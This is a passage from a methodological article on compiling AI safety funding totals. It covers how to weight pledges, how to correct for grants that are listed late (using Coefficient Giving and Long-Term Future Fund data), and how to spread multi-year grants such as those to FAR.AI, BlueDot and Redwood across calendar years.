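The total doesn't depend much on the least certain weight, 50%. Changing it to zero gives about $745m, and changing it to 100% gives about $810m. Cutting the weight on approved money from 99% to 90% would lower the total by about $50m. These totals are estimates of what the Foundation will eventually pay. A total for 2026 would also need an estimate of how much it will pay by December.

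The evidence for choosing weights is thin. The 99% comes from Coefficient Giving's experience with its own grants, and a newer funder might cancel more often. No comparable record exists for pledges. Of the five promises described above, donors awarded the two People-First funds in full and distributed most of the Frontier Model Forum's money. The Navigation Fund's pledge apparently lapsed, and the FTX Future Fund collapsed with grants unpaid. Even if these five were a random sample, three successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate. They aren't a random sample, because two come from the same funder and people are more likely to remember a spectacular failure than a small pledge that a donor kept.

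A better estimate would need a list of pledges recorded before their outcomes were known, with regular checks on how much each donor had awarded and paid. Until such a list exists, compilers can publish their weights beside the unweighted amounts, so that readers who disagree can use their own weights.

Weighting pledges by the probability that they will be paid doesn't work well for one as large as the OpenAI Foundation's $25bn. Each ten percentage points of probability would add $2.5bn, which is more than Manifund expects all AI safety funders together to give in 2026. The total would then depend mostly on the compiler's confidence in one donor, and the compiler would still have to guess how much of the money will go to AI safety and in which years. It is better to list the pledge separately and add money to the yearly totals only as the Foundation approves grants.

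## How long do grants take to appear, and how can the latest year be corrected?

A grant doesn't count toward a compiler's total until it appears on a public list, even if the funder has already approved and paid it. Public lists include nearly all grants from years long past, but can be missing half or more of the latest year's money. In autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI fund listed $324.3m of grants for 2025 and $240.6m for 2026. Scaling the 2026 figure from ten months to twelve gives about $289m, which is 11% less than in 2025, even though the funder expected its commitments to almost triple in 2026.

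### Between payment and publication

Coefficient Giving usually makes a grant public only after paying it, so any delay in payment also delays publication. Preparing the public entry also takes time. *Our process for publishing grant pages*, written when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, describes the steps. The communications team drafted an explanation of the grant, and the grant's investigator reviewed it, sometimes asked for edits, and could send it to the recipient for comments. Some recipients asked the funder to wait until they had sent out a press release or built a website, and some finished pages sat in a backlog.

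Open Philanthropy also put some similar grants on a single page, which it could publish before it knew the total. One page covered scholarships for people preparing for careers in AI policy. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*, some applicants were still waiting to hear from graduate schools, and Open Philanthropy would add the total once it knew all the recipients. It later changed the amount after getting $700 back in September 2020.

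A few grants never appear. Open Philanthropy gave three kinds of reason:

- **Safety:** some recipients live in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects.
- **Impact:** some work on contentious political issues, and publicity could help their opponents prepare.
- **Privacy:** some ask the funder not to publish.

Since 2023 the funder has also left out the names of most individual recipients. This doesn't affect yearly totals, because the amounts are still included, but it makes a single grant harder to follow through successive versions of the list.

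Coefficient Giving puts the delay at a few months and says its databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants, but it gives no median delay or exact percentage. The delay may have shortened since mid-2025, when the funder stopped writing summary pages for most grants. It probably still does some writing, because its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells recipients to expect a broad outline of the grant's purpose and the reasons for it.

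A delay of a few months in listing grants can make the latest year's total much too low. Suppose a funder awards $10m every month and lists each grant exactly three months later. On January 1, its list includes nine months of the past year's grants, or 75% of the total. If it instead awards $10m a month through September and $30m a month from October, the list includes $90m out of $180m, or 50%, because a larger share of the money was awarded in the last three months.

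### What changed between editions of the *Bulletin*

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has dated editions, so it shows how some of these lists changed during 2026:

| List | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI fund, grants for 2025 | 184 (July) | 189 (October 15) |
| Coefficient Giving's AI fund, grants for 2026 | 46 (July) | 75 (October 15) |
| Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund, total for 2025 | $97.0m (mid-September) | $85.0m (October 1) |
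| Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund, total for 2026 | $45.1m (October 1) | $46.3m (October 15) |
| Long-Term Future Fund, total for 2026 | $0.3m (mid-October) | $0.69m (November 1) |

GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics or disasters caused by AI. The GCR Opportunities Fund covers work on these risks that falls outside Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity funds.

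More than six months after 2025 ended, the AI fund's count of grants for that year grew by about 3%. This suggests that most of the year's grants were already public by July, though five late grants could be worth far more than 3% of the money.

The GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell by $12m, or 12%, in two weeks. Manifund suspects that the funder changed the dates or categories of some grants. If the funder moved $12m of grants from 2025 to 2026, the apparent growth between those years would rise by $24m. If it moved them to its AI fund and kept the dates, the combined total for both funds wouldn't change.

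A compiler who looked only at the combined figure could have missed this drop, because that figure rose by 2%. In July Manifund put the two funds' total for 2025 at $400m, and by October it was $409m.

The Long-Term Future Fund's total for 2026 more than doubled in two weeks because the fund added seven first-quarter grants, at least six months after that quarter ended. Even then, the database had 13 of the 18 grants in the fund's own payout chart, but only 45% of the chart's $1.52m. The five missing grants averaged about $166,000, three times the average of those in the database, so scaling up the total by the number of missing grants would have left it much too low.

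### At least $240m missing in November

Besides the $160m for Resolution and the $70m or more for Redwood Research, Manifund names a third Coefficient Giving grant that was not in the public database on November 1, 2026. This $10m grant is to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The three grants total about as much as everything the AI fund listed for 2026.

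Coefficient Giving approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation, but the database still didn't list it more than seven weeks after the funder announced it. If a funder approves grants faster without listing them faster, more of its money will be approved but not yet listed at any given time.

Other grants must have been missing too. Coefficient Giving committed $352m in August, but its AI and GCR funds together listed only about $287m for all of 2026. If all the August commitments belong in those two funds, at least $65m of them were missing, even if every listed grant dated from August. The shortfall is probably much larger, because the AI fund had already listed 46 grants for 2026 by July.

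Adding the three named grants by hand raises the 2026 total to about $527m. The remaining $473m of the $1bn that Coefficient Giving expects to commit is a mix of unlisted grants and grants not yet made. A compiler who adds grants by hand should mark them so they can be deleted when the official entries appear.

### Was the 2025 list incomplete too?

Manifund also infers that the database understates Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2025. The funder said it had committed $351m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, $26.7m more than the AI fund listed. But the two figures may cover different programmes.

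Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, the AI fund's page, includes governance and policy work, which the description of the $351m doesn't mention. Some of the fieldbuilding in the $351m may also be outside the AI fund. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* says the GCR fund supports fieldbuilding and career changes. For example, Longterm Wiki's copy of the entry for the 2025 grant to ARENA, a training programme, lists the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

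Let *P* be the value of grants in the AI fund that the $351m excludes, such as policy work, and *F* the value of listed grants that the $351m includes but that sit in other funds. The amount missing from the database is then:

missing = $351m − ($324.3m − *P*) − *F* = $26.7m + *P* − *F*

If *P* is zero and *F* is $26.7m, nothing is missing. If *P* is $60m and *F* is $20m, the database lacks $66.7m, two and a half times the gap that Manifund found. Comparing the $351m with the combined total of both funds' lists doesn't help, because that total is $409.3m, $58m more than the funder said it had committed. A difference in dates could also matter, if the funder counts a grant when its staff approve it in December but the database dates it to January.

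The comparison is therefore weak evidence about 2025. A better test would use 2024, for which Coefficient Giving reports $168m under the same description. The AI fund's list for 2025 adds up to 92% of Coefficient Giving's figure. If the 2024 list also adds up to about 92%, the gap is more likely to come from a difference in scope, because late grants from 2024 should have appeared by now. If the 2024 list adds up to something close to $168m, it becomes more likely that the 2025 list is missing grants.

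### Estimating a year's final total

When past delays are a good guide to present ones, a compiler can correct the latest year with *completion factors*, the share of a year's eventual total that is visible at a given time after the year began or ended. Insurers use a similar method to estimate the cost of accidents that customers haven't yet reported.

The method needs a table of each year's total as it looked on successive dates. The figures below are invented. They come from copies of one funder's grant list, saved every January 1:

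| Award year | Seen in January 2023 | Seen in January 2024 | Seen in January 2025 | Seen in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $60m | $95m | $100m | $100m |
| 2023 | | $78m | $114m | $120m |
| 2024 | | | $98m | $133m |
| 2025 | | | | $130m |

The January 2026 list alone (the last column) shows giving rising to $133m in 2024 and then slipping to $130m in 2025, but the 2024 grants have had a year longer to appear. On the day each year ended, the list showed $98m for 2024 and $130m for 2025, a rise of 33%. The simplest correction is to compare totals at the same point after each year ended, which doesn't require estimating the final totals.

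To estimate those totals, the compiler starts with years whose totals have stopped changing. The 2022 total settled at $100m after two years, and the example assumes that the 2023 total has also settled, at $120m. One year after each of those years ended, its total was 95% complete ($95m of $100m and $114m of $120m). 2024 ended one year ago and its recorded total is $133m, so its estimated final total is $133m / 0.95 = $140m.

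The next step is to calculate how complete each of the three earlier years was on the day it ended, and to use the average for 2025:

| Award year | Listed at year-end | Final total | Completion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $60m | $100m | 60% |
| 2023 | $78m | $120m | 65% |
| 2024 | $98m | $140m (estimated) | 70% |
| 2025 | $130m | **$200m (estimated)** | 65% (average) |

The estimate for 2025 is $130m / 0.65 = $200m, so giving appears to have grown by 43% since 2024 instead of falling by 2%. The highest and lowest past factors give a range of $186m to $217m.

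Even that range may be too narrow, since the factor has risen by five percentage points a year. If the funder is publishing faster each year, 75% may be a better guess for 2025, which would lower the estimate to $173m and the growth in giving to 24%.

A compiler can test the method by applying it to an earlier year. In January 2025, the only factors available were 60% and 65%. Dividing the $98m listed for 2024 by their average would have given an estimate of $157m, about 12% above the $140m that now looks right. An error of that size in the 2025 estimate of $200m would be $24m, and publishing the estimate with that margin is more useful than publishing it alone.

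#### A year that isn't over

A total taken in November omits grants that the funder has made but not yet listed, as well as grants that it will make before the end of the year. Multiplying the total by 12/10 allows only for the grants still to be made. The 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's technical grants had this weakness.

Suppose a funder usually makes 80% of its awards, by value, before November 1, and half of that money is public by then. The completion factor on November 1 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If the list shows $60m on that date, the full-year estimate is $60m / 0.4 = $150m, whereas multiplying by 12/10 gives only $72m.

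The 80% is only reliable if the funder spreads its awards across each year in much the same way, and a surge like Coefficient Giving's in August breaks that pattern. The compiler can instead correct each month separately, using the award dates in the list. For example, if 90% of the money is usually public after nine months and 40% after three, $18m listed for January becomes $20m and $40m listed for July becomes $100m. This works badly for the most recent months. If only 5% of a month's money is usually visible, a single $1m grant that appears early produces an estimate of $20m. It is safer to leave those months out and state that they are missing.

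### Where to find old copies of the list

The *Bulletin*'s editions can't yet provide factors for Coefficient Giving, because they began in July 2026 and no year has both ended and had all its grants listed since then. Older copies of the funder's grants file would be more useful. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves dated copies of web pages and some files, is an obvious place to look. Several people have also downloaded the file for their own analyses and may still have it, and DataHub hosts an old copy. If a copy is undated, the date of its newest grant is the earliest it could have been saved.

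Archived copies of the funds' web pages are a poor substitute because their running totals don't show which year a new grant belongs to. The AI fund's page shows only a count of "570+" grants, and the GCR fund's page shows "250+" grants and "$400+ million".

The compiler also has to apply the same scope to every copy. Open Philanthropy had one database organised by focus area, while Coefficient Giving has a separate database for each fund. Matching grants by recipient, amount and date shows whether a total grew because the funder listed more grants or because it moved old ones between categories. It would also show whether the $12m that left the GCR fund's 2025 total went to another year or another fund.

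### When the correction fails

Completion factors depend on the funder publishing grants as quickly as before, and Coefficient Giving's speed may have changed. It has stopped writing most summary pages, reorganised its databases and greatly increased its giving. Less writing should make publication faster, but the additional grants could create a backlog. Factors from 2022 or 2023 might therefore be too low or too high for 2026. Comparing how long recent and older grants took to appear would help check this.

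One huge grant can also badly distort the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI fund's list is usually 60% complete at this time of year. Dividing the $240.6m listed for 2026 by 0.6 gives $401m. That is too low, because the listed grants and the three missing ones that Manifund names already total more than $480m. If the funder added Resolution's $160m to the list that same day, the estimate would rise to $668m, although the funder had given no new money.

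Very large grants are better handled separately. In the invented example, suppose $30m of the $130m listed for 2025 is a single grant, and the funder has announced another grant of $50m that isn't on the list. The remaining listed grants come to $100m. If 65% is the right factor for these smaller grants, dividing by it gives a final total of about $154m for them, and adding the two large grants brings the total to about $234m. To calculate the factor, the compiler has to leave large grants out of the earlier years too.

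A falling total can produce a factor above 100%. The total for the GCR fund's 2025 list in mid-September was 114% of its October value. Dividing a later year's total by 1.14 would make sense only if the funder routinely moved grants out of the year or the fund, and one fall isn't enough to show that it does.

A completion factor cannot account for grants that a funder never publishes, because the "eventual total" includes only grants that eventually appear on the list. The Long-Term Future Fund's database is missing about 14% of the money that its payout chart shows for the period since 2017. If the fund never adds those grants, totals from its database will remain too low. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1bn across all causes in 2025, and a compiler could estimate the share missing from its databases by comparing that figure with everything they list for that year. But the missing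 share may be different for AI. If Coefficient Giving withholds politically contentious grants more often, its published list of AI policy grants could be less complete than its list of grants for causes such as malaria nets.

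## How should a multi-year grant be spread across years?

Once a grant is on a compiler's list, the compiler still has to decide which years its money belongs to. Every method does this by giving the grant yearly *weights* that add up to one. A $10m grant with weights of 0.2 for 2025, 0.5 for 2026 and 0.3 for 2027 adds $2m, $5m and $3m to those years. The total for year y is the sum over all grants:

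total(y) = A₁ × w₁(y) + A₂ × w₂(y) + A₃ × w₃(y) + …

Here A₁ is the full amount of the first grant and w₁(y) is its weight in year y. Each grant's weights add up to one, so changing them moves money between years but leaves the grant's total the same. Award-year counting is the simplest case, with a weight of one in the year of approval and zero in every other year.

### Four ways to set the weights

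Coefficient Giving's three-year, $28.675m grant to FAR.AI shows how much the weights matter. The table takes September 2025, the month on the grant record, as the start of the term:

| Method | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the award year | $28.7m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal monthly shares | $3.2m | $9.6m | $9.6m | $6.4m |
| Payment schedule, if the funder pays a third each September | $9.6m | $9.6m | $9.6m | $0 |
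| Rising shares, in line with planned staff numbers | $1.9m | $8.3m | $11.1m | $7.4m |

If a grant is spread evenly by month, each year's weight is the number of the term's months in that year divided by the term's total months. FAR.AI's 36-month term has four months in 2025, twelve each in 2026 and 2027, and eight in 2028, so the weights are 4/36, 12/36, 12/36 and 8/36.

People who track medical research funding have long used this method. The Canadian Cancer Research Alliance, in its *Canadian Cancer Research Survey (CCRS)* (2025), assumes equal monthly instalments between a project's start and end dates unless the funder supplies better data. The Medical Research Council, a British government funder, did much the same for the *UK Health Research Analysis Report 2022*. It counted a twelve-month, £12,000 award starting on October 1, 2022 as £3,000 for that year, and calculated roughly 85%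 of its award values this way. It acknowledged that actual spending could be more accurate, but those figures arrive months after the year ends, whereas an award's size and length are often known at the start.

Some compilers count days instead of months. In *Trends in International Cancer Research Investment 2006-2018*, Abudu, Bouche and colleagues (2021) split each project's budget across calendar years in proportion to the number of days that fell in each. For FAR.AI, switching from months to days would raise the 2025 share by only about $6,000. Months are precise enough for AI safety grants, because their start dates are often uncertain by weeks.

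A compiler who wants to measure cash received, and knows when the funder pays, can instead assign the money to years by payment date. In the table, the 2025 amount is three times as large by payment date as by the monthly method, and the 2028 amount is zero, although FAR.AI would still have eight months of its term left in 2028.

Equal shares also suit a fast-growing recipient poorly. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year, according to its January announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The last row of the table assumes 15 researchers until the end of 2025, steady growth to 30 during 2026, and 30 from then on. That gives 60 researcher-months in 2025, 270 in 2026, 360 in 2027 and 240 in 2028. Each year's weight is its share of the 930 total.

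Even with a published hiring plan, these weights depend on what the grant pays for. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) describes the grant as supporting the expansion of the technical research team. If it pays only for the added researchers, the 2025 share falls to zero and the 2027 share rises to $13.2m. The grant also covers a new governance team and related costs, so the number of researchers is only a rough guide to spending. Rising shares are worth using when a recipient has published its own budget for each year of the grant. Otherwise, equal monthly shares are the better default because they need only a start date and a term, and two people with the same facts will get the same answer.

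#### A mixed rule from climate philanthropy

ClimateWorks, which tracks philanthropic spending on climate change, uses annual payments whenever it knows them, according to its *Funding trends 2024* (2025). It leaves out major pledges until payments begin, and it would count a $50m gift paid out over ten years as $5m a year. If it doesn't know how long a grant lasts, it assumes one year and counts the whole amount in the first year.

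Assuming that a grant of unknown length lasts one year is simple, but later corrections can look like changes in giving. If ClimateWorks learned that a $9m grant ran for three years, it would cut the first year's total by $6m and add $3m to each of the next two. ClimateWorks revises its figures every year and warns that they may differ between editions. The rule would also work badly for Coefficient Giving's database, which has no field for a grant's length. All $28.7m of FAR.AI's grant would count toward 2025, nine times as much as under the monthly method.

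### Three grants, counted both ways

The next table applies the monthly method to FAR.AI, BlueDot and Redwood Research, all of which receive money from Coefficient Giving. BlueDot's grant is for $25,649,888 over three years, and the calculation assumes that it started in June 2025. Redwood Research's is for more than $70m over two years, and the calculation uses $70m, starting in September 2026, when Coefficient Giving announced the grant.

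| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $3.2m | $9.6m | $9.6m | $6.4m | $28.7m |
| BlueDot | $5.0m | $8.5m | $8.5m | $3.6m | $25.6m |
| Redwood Research | $0 | $11.7m | $35.0m | $23.3m | $70.0m |
| **Total, spread by month** | **$8.2m** | **$29.8m** | **$53.1m** | **$33.3m** | **$124.3m** |
| **Total, by award year** | **$54.3m** | **$70.0m** | **$0** | **$0** | **$124.3m** |

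(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Award-year counting gives the highest total in 2026 and nothing in 2027. With spreading, 2027 has the highest total, because it is the only year in which these grants fund all three organisations for all twelve months.

The assumed start month matters most for the largest grant. Each month a grant's start is delayed moves one month's share of the money from its first year to its last, about $0.7m for BlueDot, $0.8m for FAR.AI and $2.9m for Redwood. If Redwood's grant started in January 2027 instead of September 2026, the spread total for 2026 would fall from $29.8m to $18.1m. A compiler short of time should therefore look up the start dates of the few largest grants and assume the rest.

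### Grants with no stated term

A grant's description sometimes indicates its length. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, $1,866,559 for general support. It did not state a term, but it described the award as an "exit grant" that would provide about a year of operational support, so twelve months is a reasonable term to assume.

If the text doesn't indicate a grant's term, dividing the award by the amount the funder usually contributes to the recipient's yearly budget may give a rough estimate in years. For example, if a laboratory spends $4m a year and one funder usually covers half, a $6m grant from that funder would last three years. If the laboratory's budget doubled after the first year, the funder's half would be $2m and then $4m, and the grant would last only two years. Using a budget from before an expansion therefore tends to overestimate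 the term.

As a last resort, an analyst can estimate a grant's length from similar grants by the same funder. Coefficient Giving's recent grants to FAR.AI, BlueDot and Epoch AI run for three years, and Redwood's runs for two. Matching by size alone can mislead. Open Philanthropy's $264,666 grant to the University of Oxford for a project on protecting AI systems from theft covered two years, while its much larger grant to the Center for AI Safety covered one. The grant's purpose and the type of recipient are probably better guides.

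An inferred term should produce a range. Coefficient Giving announced its grant to Resolution in July 2026 without giving a term. These are the yearly shares of the $108m base, assuming that the term began that month:

| Assumed term | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $27.0m | $54.0m | $27.0m | $0 | $0 |
| Three years | $18.0m | $36.0m | $36.0m | $18.0m | $0 |
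| Four years | $13.5m | $27.0m | $27.0m | $27.0m | $13.5m |

Terms of two and three years best fit the funder's other large grants, so a compiler could report $18m to $27m for 2026 and $36m to $54m for 2027. The conditional $52m needs its own row, with the probability weight described earlier. When adding up many grants, the compiler should calculate the yearly totals once using the short term for every grant and once using the long term. Picking whichever term gives the lowest figure in each year would mix the two, and the yearly shares wouldn't add up to the grants.

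### Late starts, renewals and top-ups

The term should run from the date the funded work can begin, even if the funder approved the grant months earlier. If FAR.AI's grant had started in November 2025 instead of September, its 2025 share would have halved to $1.6m and its 2028 share would have risen to $8.0m. A grant approved in December for work starting in January adds nothing to the total for the year it was approved.

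The compiler also has to use the same kind of year for every funder. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management's *Example Forms and Budget Entries* includes an $800,000 grant that runs from October 2025 to September 2029. The state's financial years start in July, so the grant is spread over five of them, covering 9, 12, 12, 12 and 3 months. If each month gets an equal share, the grant adds $150,000 to the first financial year but only $50,000 to the first calendar year.

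#### Renewals that arrive early

BlueDot's three-year grant overlapped with a two-year grant of about $4.98m that Open Philanthropy (2024) had awarded it in August 2024. If the new term began in June 2025, the overlap lasted 14 months. A compiler can add the monthly shares of both grants, which assumes that BlueDot used them at the same time, or start counting the new grant when the old one ended. The first method gives BlueDot $10.0m in 2026, and the second gives it $5.0m.

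Adding overlapping grants together is usually better for a growing recipient. A funder that renews a grant early and at a much higher yearly rate probably wants the recipient to expand immediately. For example, Epoch AI's older grant, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, provides about $172,000 a month for two years from February 2025, whereas the new one averages $1.9m a month over three years. If the new term began in September 2026, counting the new grant only after the old one ended would move $7.6m out of 2026. Adding the two could overstate 2026 by at most $0.7m, the old grant's share for the last four months of the year.

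Some funders reduce a new grant if it overlaps with an old one. *Foundation Grant transition planning*, from the Canadian government's health research agency, CIHR, gives the example of a researcher who wins $800,000 over four years, with a three-month overlap. Three months of the new grant are worth $50,000, so CIHR reduces it to $750,000, or $187,500 a year. CIHR can do this because it decides how much to pay. A compiler shouldn't make the same deduction unless the funder has, because the yearly shares would then add up to less than the award.

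Two grants to the same recipient can also overlap when neither is a renewal. In April 2024, FAR.AI received a two-year, $1.8m grant for events and outreach, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024). That grant still had about seven months to run when the $28.7m research grant began. Since the two grants pay for largely different work, the compiler should add their monthly shares.

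#### Money added later

A top-up should have its own row, starting from the date the funder approved it. CSET was granted $55m over five years from January 2019, and another $8m in January 2021. If the extra money was for the three remaining years, it adds about $2.7m a year from 2021 to 2023. Spreading the combined $63m over all five years would instead put $3.2m of the top-up in 2019 and 2020, before the funder had approved it. When a database overwrites the original amount, as happened with ARENA, only an older copy of the database will show how much was added.

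### General support paid all at once

A funder may pay three years of general support in one transfer. Counting the grant by payment date puts all of it in the first year, but the recipient has to make the money last for three. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, pays for some multi-year projects up front. The AAMC, an association of American medical schools, advises institutions with such awards to budget the money for the grant's full duration. Dividing a grant into monthly shares is consistent with that advice, so it is a sensible way to estimate the work a lump sum supports.

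Dividing a grant into monthly shares doesn't account for the freedom that a lump sum gives. A recipient with three years of money in the bank can sign a lease or buy a large amount of computing power in the first month, while a recipient waiting for yearly instalments might not be able to. Coefficient Giving says that because organisations need time to hire and plan, "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". If the compiler knows that the recipient made a large purchase at the start, they can count that part of the grant entirely in the year of the purchase and spread the rest.

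### Too little money at both ends

Spreading creates errors at the start and end of a series, even if the grant list is perfect. For example, a funder awards $30m in three-year grants every January, year after year, and so supports $30m of work in every calendar year. A compiler has only the awards from 2025 to 2027:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awards on the list | $30m | $30m | $30m | Not yet made | Not yet made |
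| Spread total from those awards | $10m | $20m | $30m | $20m | $10m |
| Work funded if the funder continues as before | $30m | $30m | $30m | $30m | $30m |

The spread total triples from 2025 to 2027 and then collapses, although the funder never changes its giving. Only 2027 is right.

The totals for the early years are too low because the list lacks older grants that were still running. The same error affects the table for FAR.AI, BlueDot and Redwood. About $2.5m of BlueDot's 2024 grant falls in 2025, as does $0.9m of FAR.AI's field-building grant. Adding just these two grants raises the 2025 total by 41%, from $8.2m to $11.6m. They raise the 2026 total by only 6% and don't affect 2027, because both end before then.

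To avoid this error, a compiler has to collect awards made before the published series begins. A three-year grant that began in February 2022 still had a month to run in January 2025, so a series that starts in 2025 needs nearly three earlier years of awards, or nearly five if it includes five-year grants. CHAI's five-year renewal from January 2021 still supplies about $2.4m in 2025. If the older records are missing or unreliable, the compiler should start the series later. Abudu and colleagues started theirs in 2006 because changes in American reporting meant earlier figures weren't comparable with later ones, and an artificially low 2005 total would have exaggerated the growth to 2018.

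Future years have the opposite problem, because the funder hasn't yet made many of the grants that will pay for work in them. The total for the three organisations falls by 37% from 2027 to 2028, but only because BlueDot's grant ends in May 2028 and the other two end that August. A chart should label such years "already committed" or leave them out, because readers could otherwise mistake the drop for a forecast of cuts.

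The current year's total also omits grants that the funder has yet to make or publish. Completion factors can help correct for these omissions, and spreading makes the total less sensitive to them. Leaving out the base of Resolution's grant lowers the 2026 total by $108m under award-year counting, but by $18m to $27m if the compiler spreads the grant over two or three years. The rest of the error lowers later years' totals. A compiler who uses completion factors should estimate the missing awards first and then spread them, because a factor calculated from award-year totals doesn't apply to spread totals.

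### Does spreading invent precision?

Nobody outside FAR.AI knows exactly how much of its grant it will use in 2026, so a table that printed $9,558,333 would be too precise. Rounding and ranges solve most of this problem. Award-year counting is just as exact, and its assumption that the whole grant belongs in 2025 is less plausible, so the false precision is not a reason to prefer it as a measure of work. The monthly method puts $9.6m in 2026, and the two headcount calculations put $8.3m and $6.6m there. These estimates differ by up to $3m, but all are likely to be closer to the truth than the zero that award-year counting gives for 2026.

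A better objection is that spreading hides changes in a funder's decisions. If the funder in the $30m example stopped making grants after January 2026, its awards would drop from $30m to zero in 2027, but older grants would keep the spread total at $20m in 2027 and $10m in 2028. Someone who watched only the spread totals might take two years to realise that the funder had left the field. This is a good reason to publish the award-year totals as well, since no set of weights lets one series measure both current decisions and current work.

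Award-year totals can also suggest a change in funders' priorities that never happened. In a comment on *Historical EA funding data*, the 2022 tally of effective altruist giving, a reader noted that animal welfare funding looked much larger in 2021 than in 2022, and thought this might be partly because Open Philanthropy had made several large grants in 2021 that paid out over two or three years. The lower figure for 2022 would then reflect the timing of grants more than a loss of interest. The tally's 2025 update describes adjustments for inflation, duplicates and an unfinished year, but none for multi-year grants.

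Recipients may also spend a grant unevenly or hold some of it in reserve. A laboratory with $12m for 2025 to 2027 might spend $3m, $4m and $5m. Equal shares of $4m a year would then be $1m too high in 2025 and $1m too low in 2027, but correct over the whole term. If the laboratory instead keeps $2m as a permanent reserve, it spends only $10m on work, and the yearly totals overstate its spending by $2m, which no later year offsets. The recipient's audited accounts can show this, usually a year or more later. Until then, the compiler should describe the total as the amount that grants *provide for* each year, not as spending.

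A reserve or a promise of future money can help a recipient before the money is spent. FAR.AI says that its funding commitments help it offer researchers competitive, long-term positions. Someone who accepts such a job in 2026 may do so partly because the organisation has money for 2028. Spreading the grant assigns that money to 2028, when it will pay a salary, so the 2026 total doesn't reflect its effect on hiring that year.

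### When award-year counting is better

Award-year counting is still the right choice for studying funders' decisions, including how much money each grantmaker is responsible for approving. It also needs fewer assumptions. If most of the money on a list has no stated term, guessing the terms could produce a range of yearly totals wider than the change the compiler wants to measure. In that case, award-year totals would be more informative.

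Spreading also makes little difference for grants that last only a few months, unless many of them start near the end of the year. For longer grants, publishing both the awarded and the spread totals takes almost no extra work, since spreading already requires the award amounts. The Medical Research Council's *Methodology for MRC portfolio analysis* defines "new" awards as those the council committed to in a given period, and "active" awards as those still incurring costs during that period. A table of AI safety funding could use the same two labels.

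### A procedure that someone else can repeat

Numbering months continuously makes the calculation easy to do in a spreadsheet. January 2025 is month 12 × 2025 = 24,300, February is 24,301, and so on. If a grant starts in month s and lasts n months, the number of its months that fall in year y is:

months(y) = max(0, min(s + n, 12(y + 1)) − max(s, 12y))

FAR.AI's grant has s = 24,308 and n = 36. For 2025, the formula gives 24,312 − 24,308 = 4 months, as before. The full procedure is:

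1. Save a dated copy of each grant list, including older awards whose terms reach into the first year of the series.
2. Make one row per award, with its amount, award date, start month and term. Give top-ups and conditional amounts their own rows, and remove regrants that would count the same money twice.
3. Note the source of every start month and term, and mark those that are assumptions. For missing terms, enter a short and a long estimate using the same rules for every grant.
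4. For each row and year, multiply the amount by months(y) / n. Use a payment schedule or rising shares only if the funder or recipient has published the figures, and record that choice in the row.
5. Check that every row's weights add up to one and that the spread amounts for all years add up to the awards. Do this before rounding and before removing any years from the table.
6. Publish the spread totals beside the award-year totals, with the range from the short and long terms. Mark future years as "already committed".

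The awards to FAR.AI, BlueDot and Redwood total $124,324,888, and their unrounded yearly shares add up to the same amount. A spreadsheet that stopped at 2027 would leave out the 2028 shares, worth $33.3m, and total only $91.1m.

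## How much does the choice change apparent growth?

If a funder's commitments grow at the same rate every year, award-year counting and spreading give the same growth rate. The two rates differ when growth speeds up or slows down, or when grants get longer. Growth in AI safety commitments has sped up sharply since 2024, and some of the largest recipients now have longer grants.

### Steady growth

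Suppose commitments grow continuously at a rate g, and every grant pays for an even amount of work over D years. The work going on at any moment comes from the grants of the previous D years, each of which supplies 1/D of its amount per year. Adding these up gives:

spread total = commitments × (1 − e^(−gD)) / (gD)

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so it is about 0.693 if commitments double every year. With three-year grants, gD is 2.08 and e^(−gD) is 1/8, so the spread total is 0.875 / 2.08, or 42%, of commitments. That share stays the same every year, so the spread total also doubles every year.

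| Yearly change in commitments | Spread total as a share of commitments, two-year grants | Three-year grants |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 216% | 337% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| +20% | 84% | 77% |
| +50% | 69% | 58% |
| +100% | 54% | 42% |
| +200% | 40% | 29% |

The gap in level is harmless if a compiler uses one basis throughout, but it can badly distort a comparison that switches bases. If funding doubles every year and grants last three years, growth is 100% on either basis. Comparing last year's spread total with this year's commitments would instead show growth of 375%, and comparing last year's commitments with this year's spread total would show a fall of 16%.

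A simpler convention divides each grant into equal thirds, starting with the award year. In the same case, this gives a spread total of 58% of commitments instead of 42%, but the growth rate is still 100%. The total is higher because this convention counts a full year of work in the award year, even for a grant approved in December.

### When growth changes speed

A spread total responds late. In this invented example, a funder that makes only three-year grants has committed $100m a year for several years, then doubles its commitments three times and stops growing. The spread totals use equal thirds:

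| Year | Commitments | Growth | Spread total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | 0% | $100m | 0% |
| 2 | $200m | 100% | $133m | 33% |
| 3 | $400m | 100% | $233m | 75% |
| 4 | $800m | 100% | $467m | 100% |
| 5 | $800m | 0% | $667m | 43% |
| 6 | $800m | 0% | $800m | 20% |
| 7 | $800m | 0% | $800m | 0% |

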